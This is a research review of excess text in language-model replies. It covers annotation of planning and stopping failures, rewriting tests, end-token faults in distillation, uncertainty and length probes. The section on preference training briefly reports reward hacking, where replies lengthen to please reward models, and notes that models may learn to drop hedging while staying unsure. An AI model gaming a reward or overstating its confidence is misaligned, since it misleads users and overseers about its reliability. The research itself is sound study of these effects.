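Poddar and colleagues print a reply to a question that evidently asked how many dogs appear in a painting of dogs playing poker. The reply opens with "The answer is 'Five.'" The next two sentences name the painter and describe the painting's fame. The reply then lists four steps for identifying the painting under the heading "Step-by-step reasoning process" and ends with a remark on the skills such deduction requires.

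The sufficient answer is "Five", so the boundary falls at the end of the first sentence. Only "The answer is" comes before the number, and few annotators would object to that. Everything after the first sentence is excess, so the label is stopping failure. If the reply had named the painter before giving the number, and then continued with the four steps, the label would be mixed.

Another of their printed replies doesn't fit the scheme. It says that 10 pm Eastern Standard Time is midnight in eastern Australia during daylight saving, but the correct time is 2 pm the next day. It then discusses sunset times, the weather and Halloween. Nearly all of this is excess, but a wrong answer isn't sufficient, so the reply has no boundary and neither definition applies. Annotators need a separate label for such cases.

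### What the labels showed

Han reports labels for 80 Qwen replies and 48 SmolLM2 replies. The Qwen results are percentages, which are consistent with 40 replies to each of two prompts from the main experiment: the scope prompt (scope_minimal_sufficient) and the no-extra-help prompt (do_not_add_unasked_help). The table converts the percentages to counts.

| Replies | Planning | Stopping | Mixed | None or other |
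|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, all 80 | 8 (10%) | 19 (23.75%) | 8 (10%) | 45 |
| Qwen, scope_minimal_sufficient (40) | 7 (17.5%) | 5 (12.5%) | not given | not given |
| Qwen, do_not_add_unasked_help (40) | 1 (2.5%) | 14 (35%) | not given | not given |
| SmolLM2, baseline (24) | 5 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| SmolLM2, anti_underanswer (24) | 2 | 9 | 6 | 7 |

If we count mixed replies under both headings, 16 of the 80 Qwen replies had excess before the boundary and 27 had excess after it. More than half had neither. Because the counts are small, the 95% intervals are wide. If the 80 replies are independent, they are about 5% to 19% for the planning label alone and 16% to 34% for the stopping label alone.

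Han calls the scope prompt planning-heavy and the no-extra-help prompt stopping-heavy. The stopping-heavy description is well supported, with 14 stopping replies to 1 planning reply. The planning-heavy description has only 7 planning replies to 5 stopping replies, so changing one label from planning to stopping would produce a tie. The evidence for a difference between the two prompts is somewhat stronger. If the replies are independent, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time for planning and 3% for stopping.

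In the small SmolLM2 sample, anti_underanswer and baseline differed mainly in how often they wrote excess text after the boundary. This happened in 15 of anti_underanswer's 24 replies (9 stopping and 6 mixed) and 4 of baseline's. Excess before the boundary appeared in 8 of anti_underanswer's replies and 5 of baseline's, a difference that could easily be chance. The published Qwen counts are broken down by prompt rather than by variant, so they can't be used to make the same comparison.

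These counts may miss some excess. Han describes the SmolLM2 labels as dominant labels, so a reply with a lot of excess before the boundary and a little after it might count only as a planning failure. The study also gives each reply a planning score and a stopping score but doesn't define the scale. Baseline's 24 replies have a mean stopping score of 0.417, or 10 points in total, but only 4 of them have a stopping label and none is mixed. Unless the scale goes above 2, some replies with other labels must also have received stopping points.

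### How far to trust the labels

Han doesn't say who labelled the replies, whether more than one person did, or whether they knew which variant had produced each one. The study includes no written instructions for annotators and no measure of agreement. Similar omissions are common, according to *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. Papers often leave out annotators' training, how disagreements were settled, and agreement values, especially when the annotation is used to evaluate a model.

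Without an agreement figure for these labels, we have to estimate their reliability from similar tasks. Poddar and colleagues found fairly good agreement, except about redundant text. Other studies of excess text have found much lower agreement.

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) had people with a strong mathematical background compare pairs of correct proofs written by language models. Agreement between two annotators on a pair was scored as 100% if they gave the same verdict, 50% if only one of them had a preference, and 0% if they preferred different proofs. Agreement averaged over 80% on how hard the proofs were to follow, how much calculation they needed, and even how elegant they were. On conciseness it averaged 58.2%, compared with the 50% expected if both annotators picked a proof at random. The annotators explained that the proofs were often verbose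 in different ways, so each verdict depended on which redundant parts the annotator had noticed.

People may agree about where the poor text is and still disagree about what is wrong with it. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), three professional copy-editors marked weak passages in news articles and short answers, after three rounds of discussion to align their judgments. In the articles, between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor marked overlapped with those of another. But their agreement on whether a text had a problem with relevance was only 0.17 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.24 on a related measure that is less sensitive to how common a label is. For density, meaning how much substance a text has for its length, the two figures were 0.17 and 0.55.

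The wording of the criterion also matters. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, a 2026 audit of how AI companions describe themselves, two people judged whether one entry in a description made another redundant. Their agreement was barely above chance (kappa = 0.02). The same audit had a language model judge the 15 most similar pairs of entries under three versions of the criterion. When asked whether two entries shared an underlying theme, the model called all 15 redundant. When it had to answer no if the subject matter differed, it called one redundant. Under the final version, it called six redundant.

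Agreement can be high when the excess is obvious. *ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to pad answers with filler and repetition without adding facts. Three people then judged which of two answers was more concise. A score based on how far a language model could shorten each answer matched the human choice in 90% to 94% of comparisons, while asking a GPT model directly which answer was more concise matched it in only 39%. So people can recognise deliberately added padding, though this is little evidence of how they would judge borderline cases. Direct judgments from a language model are a poor substitute for annotators.

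Han's labels depend on judging where the answer became sufficient and whether the rest was needed. The first judgment is easy for a factual question. For a request to stay within scope, two careful readers could place the boundary a clause apart, which may be enough to change the label of a reply of 40 Chinese characters. If a second annotator disagreed about one reply in ten, that would affect eight Qwen replies, the same number that have a planning label. That much disagreement might erase the 7-to-5 split even if the 14-to-1 split remained.

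Clear instructions for identifying excess would help. *ATTNPO* (2026), a study of reasoning models, prints its instructions for classifying each step of a solution as redundant, necessary or uncertain. A step that contains both redundant and necessary content counts as uncertain, and a check made after the correct conclusion usually counts as redundant. That last rule is debatable, but readers can see it and apply it themselves.

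### From position to cause

Even perfectly reliable labels would record only where the excess text appears, so a planned caveat at the end of a response counts as a stopping failure. For example, all of the excess in the reply about the painting comes after the answer, but the heading for the reasoning steps suggests a fixed format of an answer followed by an explanation. The model may have learned this format from its training examples, which would make the excess a problem of content selection rather than stopping.

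The same difficulty affects the strongest contrast in the Qwen labels. Under the prompt not to add unasked help, nearly all the single-type failures came after the boundary. But offers of further help, suggested next steps and related tips normally follow an answer. A model that had planned such a tip before it started writing would still put it at the end. The 14 stopping labels may therefore reflect the kind of content the prompt forbids.

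Other fields face the same problem. *WorldFailBench* (2026), which sorts robots' failures into faults of planning and faults of execution, states that its labels describe visible behaviour and do not establish internal causes. It labels unclear cases "indeterminate". *Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) attributes everything after the first correct answer in a reasoning trace to a failure to stop. Han's study falls between the two. It presents its labels as behavioural evidence and makes no claim about the model's internal workings, but uses them to support the conclusion that both selection and continuation contribute to the extra text.

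### Compression and pruning

Rewriting starts from a different question: would the reply still be too long if it were better worded? Compression keeps all the information and shortens the wording. Pruning removes information that the request didn't need. Suppose a user asks only how long to hard-boil an egg, and the reply is:

> The egg needs to boil for about ten minutes. Cooling it in cold water afterward will make it easier to peel.

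Compression might give "Boil for about ten minutes, then cool in cold water for easier peeling," while pruning might give "Boil for about ten minutes." If compression makes a reply short enough, the problem was wordiness; if not, the reply contains too much information.

Terms vary between studies. Ghafari and colleagues use "pruned text" for a version of a text that keeps the core meaning but drops the non-essential words, which Han would call compression.

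Han reports the following average lengths, in English characters for SmolLM2 and Chinese characters for Qwen.

| Model and variant | Original | Compressed | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, baseline | 278.0 | 172.9 | 99.8 |
| SmolLM2, anti_underanswer | 337.1 | 251.7 | 117.5 |
| Qwen 7B, baseline | 32.62 | 27.75 | 31.25 |
| Qwen 7B, anti_underanswer | 100.62 | 79.25 | 83.12 |
| Qwen 7B, minimal_boundary | 26.00 | 22.75 | 19.38 |

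On SmolLM2, compression shortened baseline's replies by 38% and anti_underanswer's by 25%, so the length gap between them grew from 59.1 characters to 78.8. Pruning then reduced the gap to 17.7. Compression should have narrowed the gap if anti_underanswer had merely been wordier than baseline, so the extra length evidently came from extra information. Han describes the same pattern for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but doesn't give lengths.

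The pruned versions also give a rough estimate of how much of each reply was unnecessary. Pruning cut the average length by 64% for baseline and 65% for anti_underanswer. If the pruned versions are sufficient answers, both variants produced about the same proportion of unnecessary text, and anti_underanswer produced more necessary and unnecessary text alike. But the study doesn't report whether anyone checked that the pruned versions still answered the request.

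The 7-billion-parameter results don't fit this pattern. For baseline and anti_underanswer, the pruned versions were about four characters longer than the compressed ones. Pruning removed only 17% of anti_underanswer's text, although its replies were three times as long as baseline's. Anti_underanswer's replies were 68 characters longer than baseline's before rewriting and about 52 characters longer after either kind of rewriting. Han treats this test as auxiliary because its results depend on the prompt. The test was probably also very small, since all nine averages are multiples of one eighth, allowing for rounding, which suggests that each came from eight replies.

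Pruned text can be longer than compressed text simply because deleting a few unneeded facts and leaving the remaining sentences unchanged may save less than tightening every sentence. Baseline's replies averaged only 33 characters, so they may have contained little to delete. That explanation is less convincing for anti_underanswer.

The rewriter may also have compressed the responses badly. Han doesn't identify the rewriter, but calls the 7B starting point "neutral" and refers to "prompt variants", which suggests that a model wrote each version from a different instruction. If that model was the variant under test, whatever made the original long could also have lengthened the rewrite. The test would then measure how well each variant follows an instruction to shorten, and a long compressed version wouldn't necessarily mean that the original was full of information.

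Using a single outside rewriter for all the variants would avoid this problem. Petrov and colleagues had one model shorten each proof as far as possible without changing its argument, then divided the original word count by the new one. The ratio ranged from 1.43 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 3.51 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, which means a typical Gemini proof shrank to less than a third of its length. In a separate check, 94.1% of the rewrites were judged fully equivalent to the originals. A second rewriter cut more text and kept the argument intact less often (88.1%), but the models' ranking barely changed. The length of a rewritten reply therefore depends on the rewriter, but comparisons between models seem to depend on it less.

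A pruned reply shouldn't be equivalent to the original, so instead someone has to judge whether it still gives users what they need. Ghafari and colleagues note that legally required disclosures in finance, or extra explanation in teaching, can look redundant but still be essential. Deleting them would overstate the excess.

### What rewriting can't separate

Han uses compression and pruning to test whether a reply includes too much before a sufficient answer, and forced prefixes to test whether it continues afterwards. But pruning also removes unneeded information that comes after a sufficient answer. In the egg example, it would remove the advice about cold water, which compression would keep. A model that had planned to give only the cooking time could have written the same reply if it then carried on because its stop probability was low.

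The SmolLM2 result therefore separates content from wording but not planning from stopping. Continuing a reply usually adds information too, so both accounts predict that pruning will shorten the replies more than compression does.

Compression can also remove text caused by a failure to stop, so it doesn't test wording alone. If a reply repeats itself after giving the answer, a rewriter can delete the repetition without losing information. Petrov and colleagues found that Grok-4.1-Fast sometimes wrote out its entire solution twice. The second copy is a stopping failure by position because it follows a complete answer, but compression would remove it. If anti_underanswer tends to continue with new material and baseline tends to repeat itself, compression would shorten baseline more even if both were equally prone to continuing past the answer.

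Combining the methods would show how much excess each kind of failure contributes. An annotator could mark the boundary in the original reply, and a rewriter could then delete unneeded text without rewording the rest. Researchers could count the deleted characters on each side of the boundary, whereas Han's labels count a stray clause and a long list equally. To learn about causes, they would still need to check whether the deleted content recurs across several replies to the same request.

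### The conflict with the forced-prefix results

The scope prompt received more planning labels (7) than stopping labels (5). Yet in the forced-prefix test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, anti_underanswer wrote more than baseline after a complete answer, and the difference was clearest under this prompt. If planning were the main problem under this prompt, supplying the answer should have removed most of the difference.

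The conflict arises partly because the annotation and the forced-prefix test compare different prompts. The annotation compares the scope prompt with the no-extra-help prompt, while the forced-prefix test compares the scope prompt with a neutral one. The no-extra-help prompt, which has by far the most stopping labels, apparently wasn't in the forced-prefix test, because the overall gap of 1.54 characters is exactly the average of the gaps under the other two prompts. That prompt might have shown an even larger gap.

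The two methods also measure different quantities. The labels give the share of replies with each failure across all variants, whereas the forced-prefix gap is the difference between two variants. Suppose all three variants tended to put too much before the answer under the scope prompt, but only anti_underanswer also kept writing after it. The labels would then show mostly planning failures, and the forced-prefix test would still show a clear gap. A few long continuations could also produce a gap in average length while adding only a few stopping labels.

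A third explanation needs only content selection. Supplying the answer may have just changed where the same content appears, so background that is labeled as planning in a complete reply would count as continuation in the forced-prefix test.

Running both methods on the same requests under all three prompts, and analyzing the variants separately, would remove the first two explanations. Comparing what each variant adds after a supplied answer with what it writes before its own answer would test the third.

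## How training and uncertainty change content and stopping

If choosing too much content and failing to stop are separate problems, training should sometimes change one without changing the other. One method of training small models has a fault that comes close to doing this, because it directly damages the model's ability to stop.

### When two models use different end tokens

On-policy distillation trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. The student writes a response, and training scores each token by comparing the probabilities that the two models gave it:

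$$A = \log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}}{p_{\text{student}}}$$

A positive score makes the token more likely in future, and a negative score makes it less likely. Under this training, students' responses sometimes get longer and longer until many hit the length limit. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this growth to the end token.

The main student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which ends its text with the token that closes a document. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, had already been trained for conversation and mostly uses the token that closes a turn. Suppose the student reaches a good stopping point and assigns 80% probability to the document token, while the teacher assigns 90% to the turn token and only 0.1% to the document token. The document token then scores log(0.001/0.8), or about −6.7, so training makes the student less likely to stop even though both models put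 most of their probability on stopping there.

The student can't easily switch to the teacher's token either. Training scores only the tokens that the student writes, and the student gave the teacher's token a probability of about 1 in 100 billion. Over the run, the student's probability for its own end token fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero.

Having the software end the response at either token changed almost nothing, because the student hardly ever produced the second one. Treating the two tokens as a single action and adding their probabilities before comparing the models did work. In the example, the teacher's total is 90.1% and the student's is 80%, so stopping scores about +0.12 instead of −6.7. Two other corrections, which moved all of the teacher's stop probability onto the student's token, worked about as well.

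Without a correction, many of the Qwen3 student's responses grew to the training limit of 7,168 tokens. With it, the average response lengths of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 students were fairly close to their teachers', while the Llama 3.2 student's responses stayed noticeably longer than its teacher's. The study plots these averages but doesn't list them. It also prints three responses, produced without the correction, that ran to a test limit of 8,192 tokens.

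| Problem | Tokens up to the first correct answer | Tokens after it | Share after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23, problem 10 | 1,094 | 7,098 | 86.6% |
| AIME24, problem 7 | 759 | 7,433 | 90.7% |
| AMC23, problem 0 | 462 | 7,730 | 94.4% |

The first response repeats its final answer 704 times. The second gives the correct answer, tries to verify it with numbers that don't fit, and then repeats one guess 371 times. Neither ending seems to be a choice of content. The corrected and uncorrected runs differed only in how they treated end tokens, so the cause of their different results is unusually clear.

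Especially under one of the two answer formats, the student kept its gains in accuracy while its responses grew much longer, so its problem-solving ability seems to have been preserved. But accuracy is a coarse measure of content, and the study doesn't compare what the two runs wrote before the answer.

The correction doesn't remove every cause of growth. Yang and colleagues also trained students from K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model with published versions from several stages of its training. The earliest version gave the teacher's end token enough probability for it to be sampled, and learned to use it. But later in the run, its probabilities for both end tokens collapsed, and almost all its responses reached the limit. The same thing happened more gradually with the correction. The researchers leave the cause of this collapse open.

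They do offer a possible reason for some of the earlier growth. A student that continues will meet further disagreements with the teacher, while one that stops will not. Scoring each token separately ignores those later disagreements. Compared with a rule that counts them, it pushes the end token's score up by less, and the shortfall is

$$p \times C$$

where p is the current stop probability and C is the average disagreement still to come. The shortfall disappears as the student comes to resemble the teacher, which fits runs in which length rose at first and then fell.

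### Training a captioning model to stop later

In *The Devil is in the EOS*, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) deliberately lowered the stop probability of image-captioning models that had learned from short captions. After a model wrote a caption, training made the end token less likely at the point where the caption had ended. Nothing in the training showed the model what a longer caption should contain.

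| Model | Average words before | Average words after |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 OPT | 11.61 | 34.25 |
| BLIP-2 T5 | 10.12 | 43.56 |
| PaliGemma | 10.29 | 23.41 |

Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva report that the new details were spread through the captions. If training had changed only stopping, we would expect the old captions with more text attached. For one photograph, BLIP-2 T5 originally wrote "a little boy and girl hugging in front of some trees". After training, it began with the children standing in front of Christmas trees by a road, moved the hug to a second sentence, and described lit-up houses in a third. The claim that the details were spread throughout is a little too strong for this example, because the houses come at the end, but the opening also changed.

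By contrast, forbidding the end token while the original model wrote produced text that read like several short captions strung together. On one test set, BLIP-2 T5 wrote 30 words this way, and GPT-4 rated their coherence at 1.33 out of 5. The trained version wrote 34 words and scored 3.27, slightly above the original model's 3.13 without this restriction. The original model mostly repeated itself when forced to continue, while the trained version added new content. Some of that content was wrong. On another test set, the rate of objects that didn't match the reference captions rose from 2.4% to 7.3%.

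Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva suggest that a penalty on one token changed the rest of the caption because it moved probability away from whole groups of captions that tend to end early. Their method makes this plausible. They trained only the component that passes information from the image to the language model and froze everything else, so the training had to work by altering what the model received about the picture before it wrote its first word. Training the language model itself might have affected content less.

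### Training on the end token or the whole ending

Han tested whether the end token alone could explain long replies by varying which parts of the example replies counted in training. One version learned only from the opening of each reply, a second from the opening and the true end token, and a third from the opening and the closing stretch, or tail span. Adding the end token shortened the model's replies, and adding the tail span shortened them more.

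This rules out the narrowest form of the continuation account, in which the model has learned everything about a reply except to produce the final token. If that were the whole problem, teaching the token should have helped at least as much as teaching the ending. The fault in on-policy distillation is much closer to this form, since changing how training scored the end tokens removed most of the growth.

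But the result doesn't show that the rest of the problem is content selection. A stop probability always depends on the prefix. If the model learns to produce an end token after "Boil the egg for ten minutes", that helps only when its own reply reaches those words or something similar. A model that never learned how replies end may write something else and not reach a prefix where it learned to stop. Training on the tail span teaches both the final content and how to reach the end token, so it should help more whether the remaining problem is content selection or stopping.

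The tail span also contains many more tokens than the single end token, so it provides more training. A useful control would be to train on an equally long stretch from the middle of each reply.

Han also compared the probabilities of candidate continuations at a single branching point. The model's bias toward continuing there was too small to explain the extra length, which is further evidence against a fault confined to one step.

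### Adding a second stage of training

Further training shows more directly whether content and stopping change together. Han gave a second round of training to variants that had finished their first. One of these second rounds used example replies, while the others used preferences between pairs of replies. The table shows Qwen's average reply length in Chinese characters under the scope prompt and the average amount of text it added after a supplied sufficient answer.

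| First stage, then second stage | Reply length | Text added after a supplied answer |
|---|---|---|
| baseline, then anti_underanswer examples | 22.16 → 97.42 | 2.54 → 55.83 |
| baseline, then preference for expanded replies | 22.16 → 47.17 | 2.54 → 28.00 |
| anti_underanswer, then preference for minimal replies | 40.38 → 13.00 | 4.08 → 1.00 |
| minimal_boundary, then preference for baseline replies | 27.28 → 21.67 | 2.51 → 8.42 |

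In the first three rows, both measures moved in the same direction. The first row has the largest changes, with 95% intervals of 55 to 97 characters for the increase in reply length and 46 to 61 for the increase in continuation. Both intervals are wide but far from zero. The second-stage figures come from only 12 replies and 12 continuations each, and the comparison models answered a larger set of cases, so some of the difference in results could come from the different cases.

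In the third row, replies became 27 characters shorter, but continuation past an answer could fall by at most 4 characters because there was so little to begin with. By this measure, most of the shortening came from elsewhere. In the fourth row, the two measures moved in opposite directions, though both intervals include zero.

The preference results also warrant some caution because Han discarded runs with broken data and reports the strongest usable run in the second row. Larger stable runs showed an effect in the same direction, but not a stronger one.

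SmolLM2 behaved differently. Its results, in English characters, are as follows.

| Training | avoid_underanswer | scope_minimal_sufficient | do_not_add_unasked_help | Text added after a supplied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | 229.2 | 137.7 | 174.0 | 80.3 |
| baseline, then anti_underanswer | 229.8 | 138.8 | 154.0 | 9.4 |
| anti_underanswer | 312.5 | 225.7 | 264.5 | 133.0 |
| anti_underanswer, then preference for minimal replies | 269.2 | 165.3 | 207.3 | 15.5 |

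After the second stage of anti_underanswer training, baseline's replies were almost exactly as long as before under the first two prompts and 20 characters shorter under the third. But the text it added after a supplied answer fell from 80.3 characters to 9.4. Han takes this as a sign that the Qwen pattern transfers less consistently to SmolLM2. It also suggests that reply length and continuation can change separately, though Han doesn't claim this.

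If continuation had been adding about 80 characters to ordinary replies, losing most of it should have made them much shorter. The model may have started putting more content before its stopping point, as the anti_underanswer examples would encourage, and this happened to offset the reduction. Or the forced-prefix test may never have been a good measure of how this model ends its own replies.

The last row complicates the first of these explanations. That stage pushed in the opposite direction, towards minimal replies, but continuation fell by 88% in both cases. SmolLM2 may therefore have learned to stop after a short supplied answer from something the two stages had in common, such as extra practice with the end token or a change in formatting, and the direction of the training may have mattered little.

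Chance could also explain the separation. The SmolLM2 rows have no sample sizes or intervals. If they rest on 12 continuations, like the Qwen rows, then one runaway continuation of about 850 characters could produce the whole drop from 80.3 to 9.4. The separation is worth testing again with more replies, but it is weak evidence so far.

### How preference training rewards length

Han's second-stage preferences were built to push length in a chosen direction. Ordinary preference training can lengthen replies by accident, because raters tend to favour longer ones. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models pick up this preference because they have to score each reply with a single number, which captures length more easily than a subtle quality such as conciseness. Replies then lengthen from one round of training to the next.

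The bias doesn't always favour length, though. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared an incorrect solution, a correct one of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one just as often when the correct one is padded.

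None of the five models passed. An older model barely distinguished correct from incorrect solutions at ordinary lengths but strongly favoured correct ones when they were padded. Several newer models favoured shorter solutions, sometimes ranking a short wrong one above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long replies, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. They note that Bu and colleagues saw the same overcorrection in 2025.

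The standard formula for the ideal result of RLHF, given in *Reward Bias Substitution*, shows how a reward that does favour length can act on either content or stopping:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π_ref is the model before this training, R is the reward for reply y to prompt x, and β controls how close the model must stay to π_ref. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

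Suppose training rewards each extra sentence enough to multiply a reply's probability by 1.2. If a model stops half the time at every sentence end after its answer, its chance of continuing at each one rises from 50% to 60%, and its average number of extra sentences rises from 1 to 1.5. If a model always stops after its answer but puts a sentence of background before it in half of its replies, the same reward raises that share to about 55%.

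The same reward makes the first model continue longer and the second put more content before its answer. It strengthens whatever already made some replies longer than others. The first model changes more because the bonus applies again with each additional sentence.

Evaluators may also reward information more than length. An analysis of language models as judges, described by Borisov and colleagues, found that longer responses win mainly because they contain more information. Such judging would do little to encourage repetition, but it would encourage a model to add facts, either before or after a sufficient answer.

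Penalising length appears to change what a model says as well as where it stops. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment that trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward that fell as the response grew. The responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, though its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. In runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had started, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in trivia accuracy.

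### Does uncertainty make replies longer?

A model might also write more because it is unsure of the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this verbosity compensation and compare it to human hesitation. They gave 14 models questions with reference answers of no more than three words, and asked for the most concise answer possible. They counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o was verbose on 15% to 50% of questions, depending on the data set.

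Verbose responses were usually less accurate, and the models were less certain when generating them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how models choose the first token. An uncertain model spreads its probability over many possible openings and can end up choosing a safe but uninformative one. Such an opening often can't stand alone as an answer, so the model has to generate more text. For example, one model answered "It is very large" to a question about the size of a data set, when the correct answer was 3029.

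On this explanation, uncertainty affects which content the model selects, since the problem starts before the model has given any answer. Listing several guesses more closely resembles continuing past a sufficient answer, although the response never reaches one if every guess is wrong. Hard questions could also explain the link between uncertainty and length, since they may make a model both less certain and more long-winded.

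Han found the opposite pattern in a small check of 24 replies from the anti_underanswer variant. The shorter half averaged 27.75 characters and had an entropy of 3.398, while the longer half averaged 103.75 characters and had an entropy of 2.550. If the entropies are in nats, they correspond to a choice among about 30 equally likely tokens for the shorter replies and 13 for the longer ones. The longer replies also had a wider probability gap between the two most likely tokens (0.301 versus 0.211).

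The two studies measured quite different things.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Han |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 14 existing models | one fine-tuned variant of a small model |
| Requests | questions with answers of one to three words | requests under a neutral or a minimal-answer prompt |
| What counts as long | more than three tokens | the longer half of 24 replies |
| Measure of uncertainty | perplexity, or disagreement among sampled answers | entropy and the gap between the top two tokens |

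Even Han's shorter replies average about 15 to 19 tokens, so most of them would probably count as verbose by the 2024 standard. The 2024 study compares a bare answer with a slightly longer one, while Han's compares a sentence with a paragraph.

The measures can also give different results for the same reply. Disagreement among sampled answers shows whether the model is unsure what the answer is. Entropy during writing also reflects uncertainty about wording, and it may fall as the reply's direction becomes clear. If the first 10 tokens of a reply have an entropy of 4 and every later token has an entropy of 2, a 20-token reply averages 3 and a 40-token reply averages 2.5, though the model was equally unsure at the start of both. Han also looked at first-token statistics, which would avoid this problem, but the published figures cover only entropy and the gap between the top two tokens.

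Grouping the same 24 replies by prompt changes the relationship between length and entropy. Replies to the minimal-answer prompt were longer than replies to the neutral one, but their entropy was slightly higher (3.021 against 2.926). The check has no baseline replies, so it can't show whether anti_underanswer is more or less certain than baseline. It gives some reason to doubt that uncertainty explains this one variant's long replies, but provides little evidence about short factual questions.

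Preference training may also have weakened the link between uncertainty and length since 2024. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it included an admission of doubt. A model trained on their scores could learn to leave out the hedging while remaining just as unsure, and its short answers would then be no more reliable than its long ones.

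## What a model's internal states reveal about planned length

A model's internal states might show whether it had planned extra content before it gave a sufficient answer, which the finished reply and its stop probabilities can't show. If a model plans a long reply, its internal states should contain some sign of the length before it produces the first word. Researchers can look for that sign with a probe, a small model trained to predict a quantity from another model's internal states.

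### How a probe works

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a hidden state, a list of typically several thousand numbers that represents the token in its context. To train a probe for reply length, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Have the model answer several thousand prompts, and save the hidden state at the last token of each prompt.
2. Count the tokens in each reply.
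3. Fit a formula that predicts the count from the saved state, without changing the language model.
4. Test the formula on new prompts.

The simplest formula is linear:

$$\hat{T} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of fixed weights, b is a constant and T̂ is the predicted length. The probe multiplies each number in the state by its weight and adds up the results. It can do very little calculation, so an accurate prediction suggests that the state already held information about length in a simple form.

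A probe's success at predicting response length doesn't mean the model uses the information. Suppose a model gives long replies to history questions and short ones to arithmetic questions. A probe could predict length just from the topic, even if nothing in the model represents length. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning.

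### Estimating length before the first word

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared each probe with the best single guess, the median length of the test replies. The table gives the average error in tokens for Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the prompt.

| Data set | Single guess | Probe | Ratio |
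|---|---|---|---|
| Counting down from a given number | 150.2 | 5.3 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.7 | 42.3 | 0.72 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 166.3 | 115.3 | 0.69 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) | 204.2 | 117.2 | 0.57 |
| OpenThoughts-1k (long reasoning problems) | 212.2 | 141.7 | 0.67 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 57.9 | 44.2 | 0.76 |

The ratio on the natural-language data sets ranged from 0.57 to 0.88 across the three models. The counting task is much easier because the prompt fixes the length.

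Random variation in reply length accounts for most of the 42-token error on GSM8K. The software picked tokens partly at random, so the same prompt could produce replies of different lengths. When Merzouk and colleagues drew ten replies to each problem, a reply's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average, and no probe that sees only the prompt could do much better than that.

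But about half of the probe's improvement over the single guess doesn't require hidden states, because some questions tend to get longer replies. A formula that used only the question's length and words had an average error of 50.5 tokens.

The trivia results are the most relevant to excess text because a bare answer to a trivia question usually takes only a few tokens. Olmo-3-7B's replies differed from their median length by 161 tokens on average, so most of the variation must come from text beyond the bare answer. The probe reduced this error to 111 tokens, so the state at the end of the prompt carries some information about how much extra text the model will write. Not all of this text is excess, since the system prompt described an assistant that solves problems step by step, and nobody marked where a sufficient answer ended.

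### How the estimate changes during a reply

Merzouk and colleagues trained a second kind of probe to estimate, at every position in the reply, how many tokens remain. They compared it with a countdown from the estimate made at the end of the prompt. If that estimate is 200 tokens, the countdown gives about 150 after 50 tokens, whatever the model has written.

On GSM8K, the probe's average error for Llama was 36.6 tokens, compared with 44.0 for the countdown. Across all 20 combinations of model and data set, the probe was better by more than a token in 13, about equal in 2 and worse in 5. So the hidden states usually gain information about length as the reply progresses.

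The estimate can also rise. Qwen3-4B sometimes wrote "Wait" while solving GSM8K problems, usually to question what it had just written. At these 55 "Wait" tokens, the estimate rose by 72.8 tokens on average, while at comparable positions in other replies it fell by 0.7. "Wait" produced the largest average rise of the 7,938 token types in the replies.

This could mean that the model registers that it has more work to do, or that the probe has learned that a lot of text tends to follow the word "Wait". Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations, because they didn't compare "Wait" with other uses of the word.

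The study also excluded every reply that reached its 1,024-token limit, because the reply's full length was unknown. For Llama, this removed less than 0.5% of replies on GSM8K but between 31% and 37.5% on OpenThoughts-1k. These replies would matter most for studying a failure to stop, so the results can't show whether a model's internal states indicate that a reply is going to run on.

### Length in conversations and under instructions

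Merzouk's data sets contain problems and trivia rather than ordinary conversation. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, used general requests from UltraChat and AlpacaEval. They predicted response length with a small nonlinear probe, which can do more computation than a linear one. For four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probe's predictions correlated strongly with the actual lengths. The correlations were weaker for the base versions of the same models, which fits the idea that fine-tuning teaches a model how long its replies should be.

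Asking the models to estimate the length of their own replies worked much less well than probing their internal states. When Dong and colleagues tried it, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most of the chat models did only slightly better.

Dong and colleagues treat successful probing as evidence that a model plans its response. But they always took the most probable token, so each prompt had only one possible reply, and the prompt fixed every property of that reply, including its length, whether or not the model had planned it. The probes also show that a fairly simple formula can extract the length early from the model's internal states.

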